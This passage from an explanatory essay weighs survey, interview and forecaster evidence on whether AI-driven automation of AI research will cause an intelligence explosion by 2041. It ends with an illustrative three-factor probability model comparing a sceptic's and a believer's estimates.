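Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier, though not always by as much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. He also reports that Paul Christiano, long the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon.

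Naam thinks these forecasters are extending the wrong trends. Between June and October, the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could do with 80% reliability grew longer much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. This is a good reason to doubt the 2027 date, because a company can't dismiss its researchers if its agents still fail at half a day's ordinary work. The November revision also depends heavily on METR's largely secret evidence.

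For a deadline of 2041, low-probability outcomes matter more than an error of several years. In August, Lifland and colleagues each gave a date by which they were 90% confident that AI would have automated coding. Kokotajlo's was April 2030, Halstead's was January 2050 and Lifland's was October 2070. Lifland's median was only four years away, but he gave a 10% chance that automating even coding would take more than 40 years.

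### How likely is an explosion itself?

Some surveys ask how soon superintelligence would follow AI that matches people. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that it would follow within 2 years and a 75% chance within 30. The most-cited researchers gave 5% and 50%. Grace and colleagues asked a similar question in 2023 and got 10% and 60%.

They also asked directly about an intelligence explosion. They presented an argument that if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. The argument says this feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. They then asked, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

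The median answer among the 299 people who received the question was "about even", the option for 41% to 60%. It had been the same in 2016 and 2022. The median hides a wide spread. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the full results from 2016:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
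| 0–20% | 26% |

These answers are not probabilities of an explosion by 2041. Respondents were asked to assume that AI does nearly all research, in every field, and to consider a tenfold speed-up in technology as a whole. A software explosion inside AI companies would require neither condition. And because the argument is only that the loop "could" cause this speed-up, someone might call it broadly correct and still expect the speed-up not to happen.

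On a differently worded question, the median respondent gave a lower estimate, a 20% chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase within two years of AI surpassing people at every task. The median estimate for the same increase within 30 years was 80%. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median researcher doesn't quite expect a rapid acceleration but takes the possibility seriously.

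Interviews give a better idea of the reasons behind such answers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed some scepticism about explosive growth, mostly because of technical limits. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI.

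The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found 10 of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. They also didn't try to estimate how common each view is among AI researchers, so "only two of 25" is weak evidence of what researchers in general think.

On average, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave an 11% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to the rise of humans, and another 24% chance that it would be comparable to agriculture. An intelligence explosion in the 2030s would probably put AI in one of these categories, unless the rest of the world was very slow to use the results. But AI could also become as important as agriculture without an explosion, so these experts' probability of an explosion is presumably well below 35%.

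### Why do the answers differ so much?

Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Respondents asked about occupations first had to estimate when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

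Forecasts depend on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. Half of the respondents named the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the probability that AI would do so within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. Using only the first version would have moved the headline date to about 2040, and using only the second would have moved it to about 2057.

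Superforecasters are inconsistent too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-month tournament in 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts wrote out their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster expected that by 2060 a single system would be able to pass a demanding Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and quickly learn an old video game. But in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that AI would be able to fully replace human labour, or have a similarly profound effect, by 2070. About 26% of them thought this at least 50% likely, yet 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years.

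The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2026, the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047, if it arrived this century. That is 13 years earlier than the date forecast in 2022, even though the 2026 definition of AGI is harder to meet in most respects.

In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies use the newest models and have seen several confident predictions of failure proved wrong. But people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies.

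People at AI companies and in academia also have incentives to lean in opposite directions. One interviewee said that AI companies need to "raise another $20 billion every year", and predictions of self-improving AI may help with that. Another said that anyone in academia who brings up an intelligence explosion risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Clark has an obvious interest in his forecast, since his company benefits if investors believe its models will soon build their own successors. Hindustan Times adds that a market leader could also gain from a pause that stops its rivals catching up, though it considers Anthropic's leaders sincere. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a slowdown, and early dates make one seem more urgent. But in December 2025 it moved its dates later, even though this weakened its case, which is some evidence that it follows its forecasting models.

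### Multiplying three probabilities

Forecasts of different things can still be combined. The probability of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2041 is roughly

A × B × C

where

- **A** is the chance that AI becomes able to do nearly all AI research by then, if nobody deliberately stops it;
- **B** is the chance that, if so, progress would speed up enough by then to count as an explosion;
- **C** is the chance that, if both are true, no company or government prevents it.

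The inputs below are illustrations, not published forecasts. The sceptic's A is higher than the expert panel's 24% for AGI, because AI could take over AI research before most other office work. The believer's A is close to 100%, because even if a forecast of 2027 were ten years too early, four years would remain. For B, the sceptic expects a shortage of chips or ideas to stop the loop. The believer is somewhat more optimistic than Davidson and Houlden, who found that 57% of their simulations produced three years of progress in one year.

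| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| A: AI research is automated | 40% | 95% |
| B: An explosion follows | 15% | 70% |
| C: Nobody prevents it | 95% | 70% |
| Explosion by 2041 | 6% | 47% |

The believer's number is lower only for factor C. Someone who thinks an explosion is likely and dangerous should also expect some governments to try to stop it.

To find out which disagreement matters most, we can swap one input at a time:

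| Input swapped | Sceptic's answer becomes | Believer's answer becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 20% |
| B | 27% | 10% |
| C | 4% | 63% |

B, whether automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion, matters most in both columns, so it is the most useful question for the sceptic and the believer to settle.

This depends on the deadline, however. If the question were about the end of 2028, the sceptic might put A at 3% and the believer might put it at 75%. They would then differ by a factor of 25 on A and by a factor of less than 5 on B. Most of the public argument about *AI 2027* and Clark's forecast is about A over the next few years. That argument matters less over fifteen years, because many people who reject 2027 still think automated AI research is fairly likely by 2041.

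B is also easy to get wrong, because it applies only if AI has already automated AI research. A sceptic who doubts this will happen should imagine that it has. Some of the obstacles they were counting on, such as AI's lack of good research ideas, would then have been overcome. If this raised their B from 15% to 30%, their final answer would double to 11%. But automation in 2040 would leave little time for progress to speed up, so someone who expects it late should choose a lower B than someone who expects it in 2030.

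The AI Futures Project bases its dates on companies going as fast as they technically can, so a deliberate slowdown belongs entirely in C. The expert panel was asked when AGI would actually exist, so its answers already allow for some chance of a slowdown. Using the panel's numbers for A therefore requires a higher C, to avoid counting that chance twice.

C makes the least difference to the sceptic, but it could decide the outcome if A and B are both high. For example, the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 is set in a world where it would otherwise arrive in 2030. If AI research were already automated and clearly accelerating, the probability of an explosion would depend almost entirely on whether governments could agree on and enforce such a delay.
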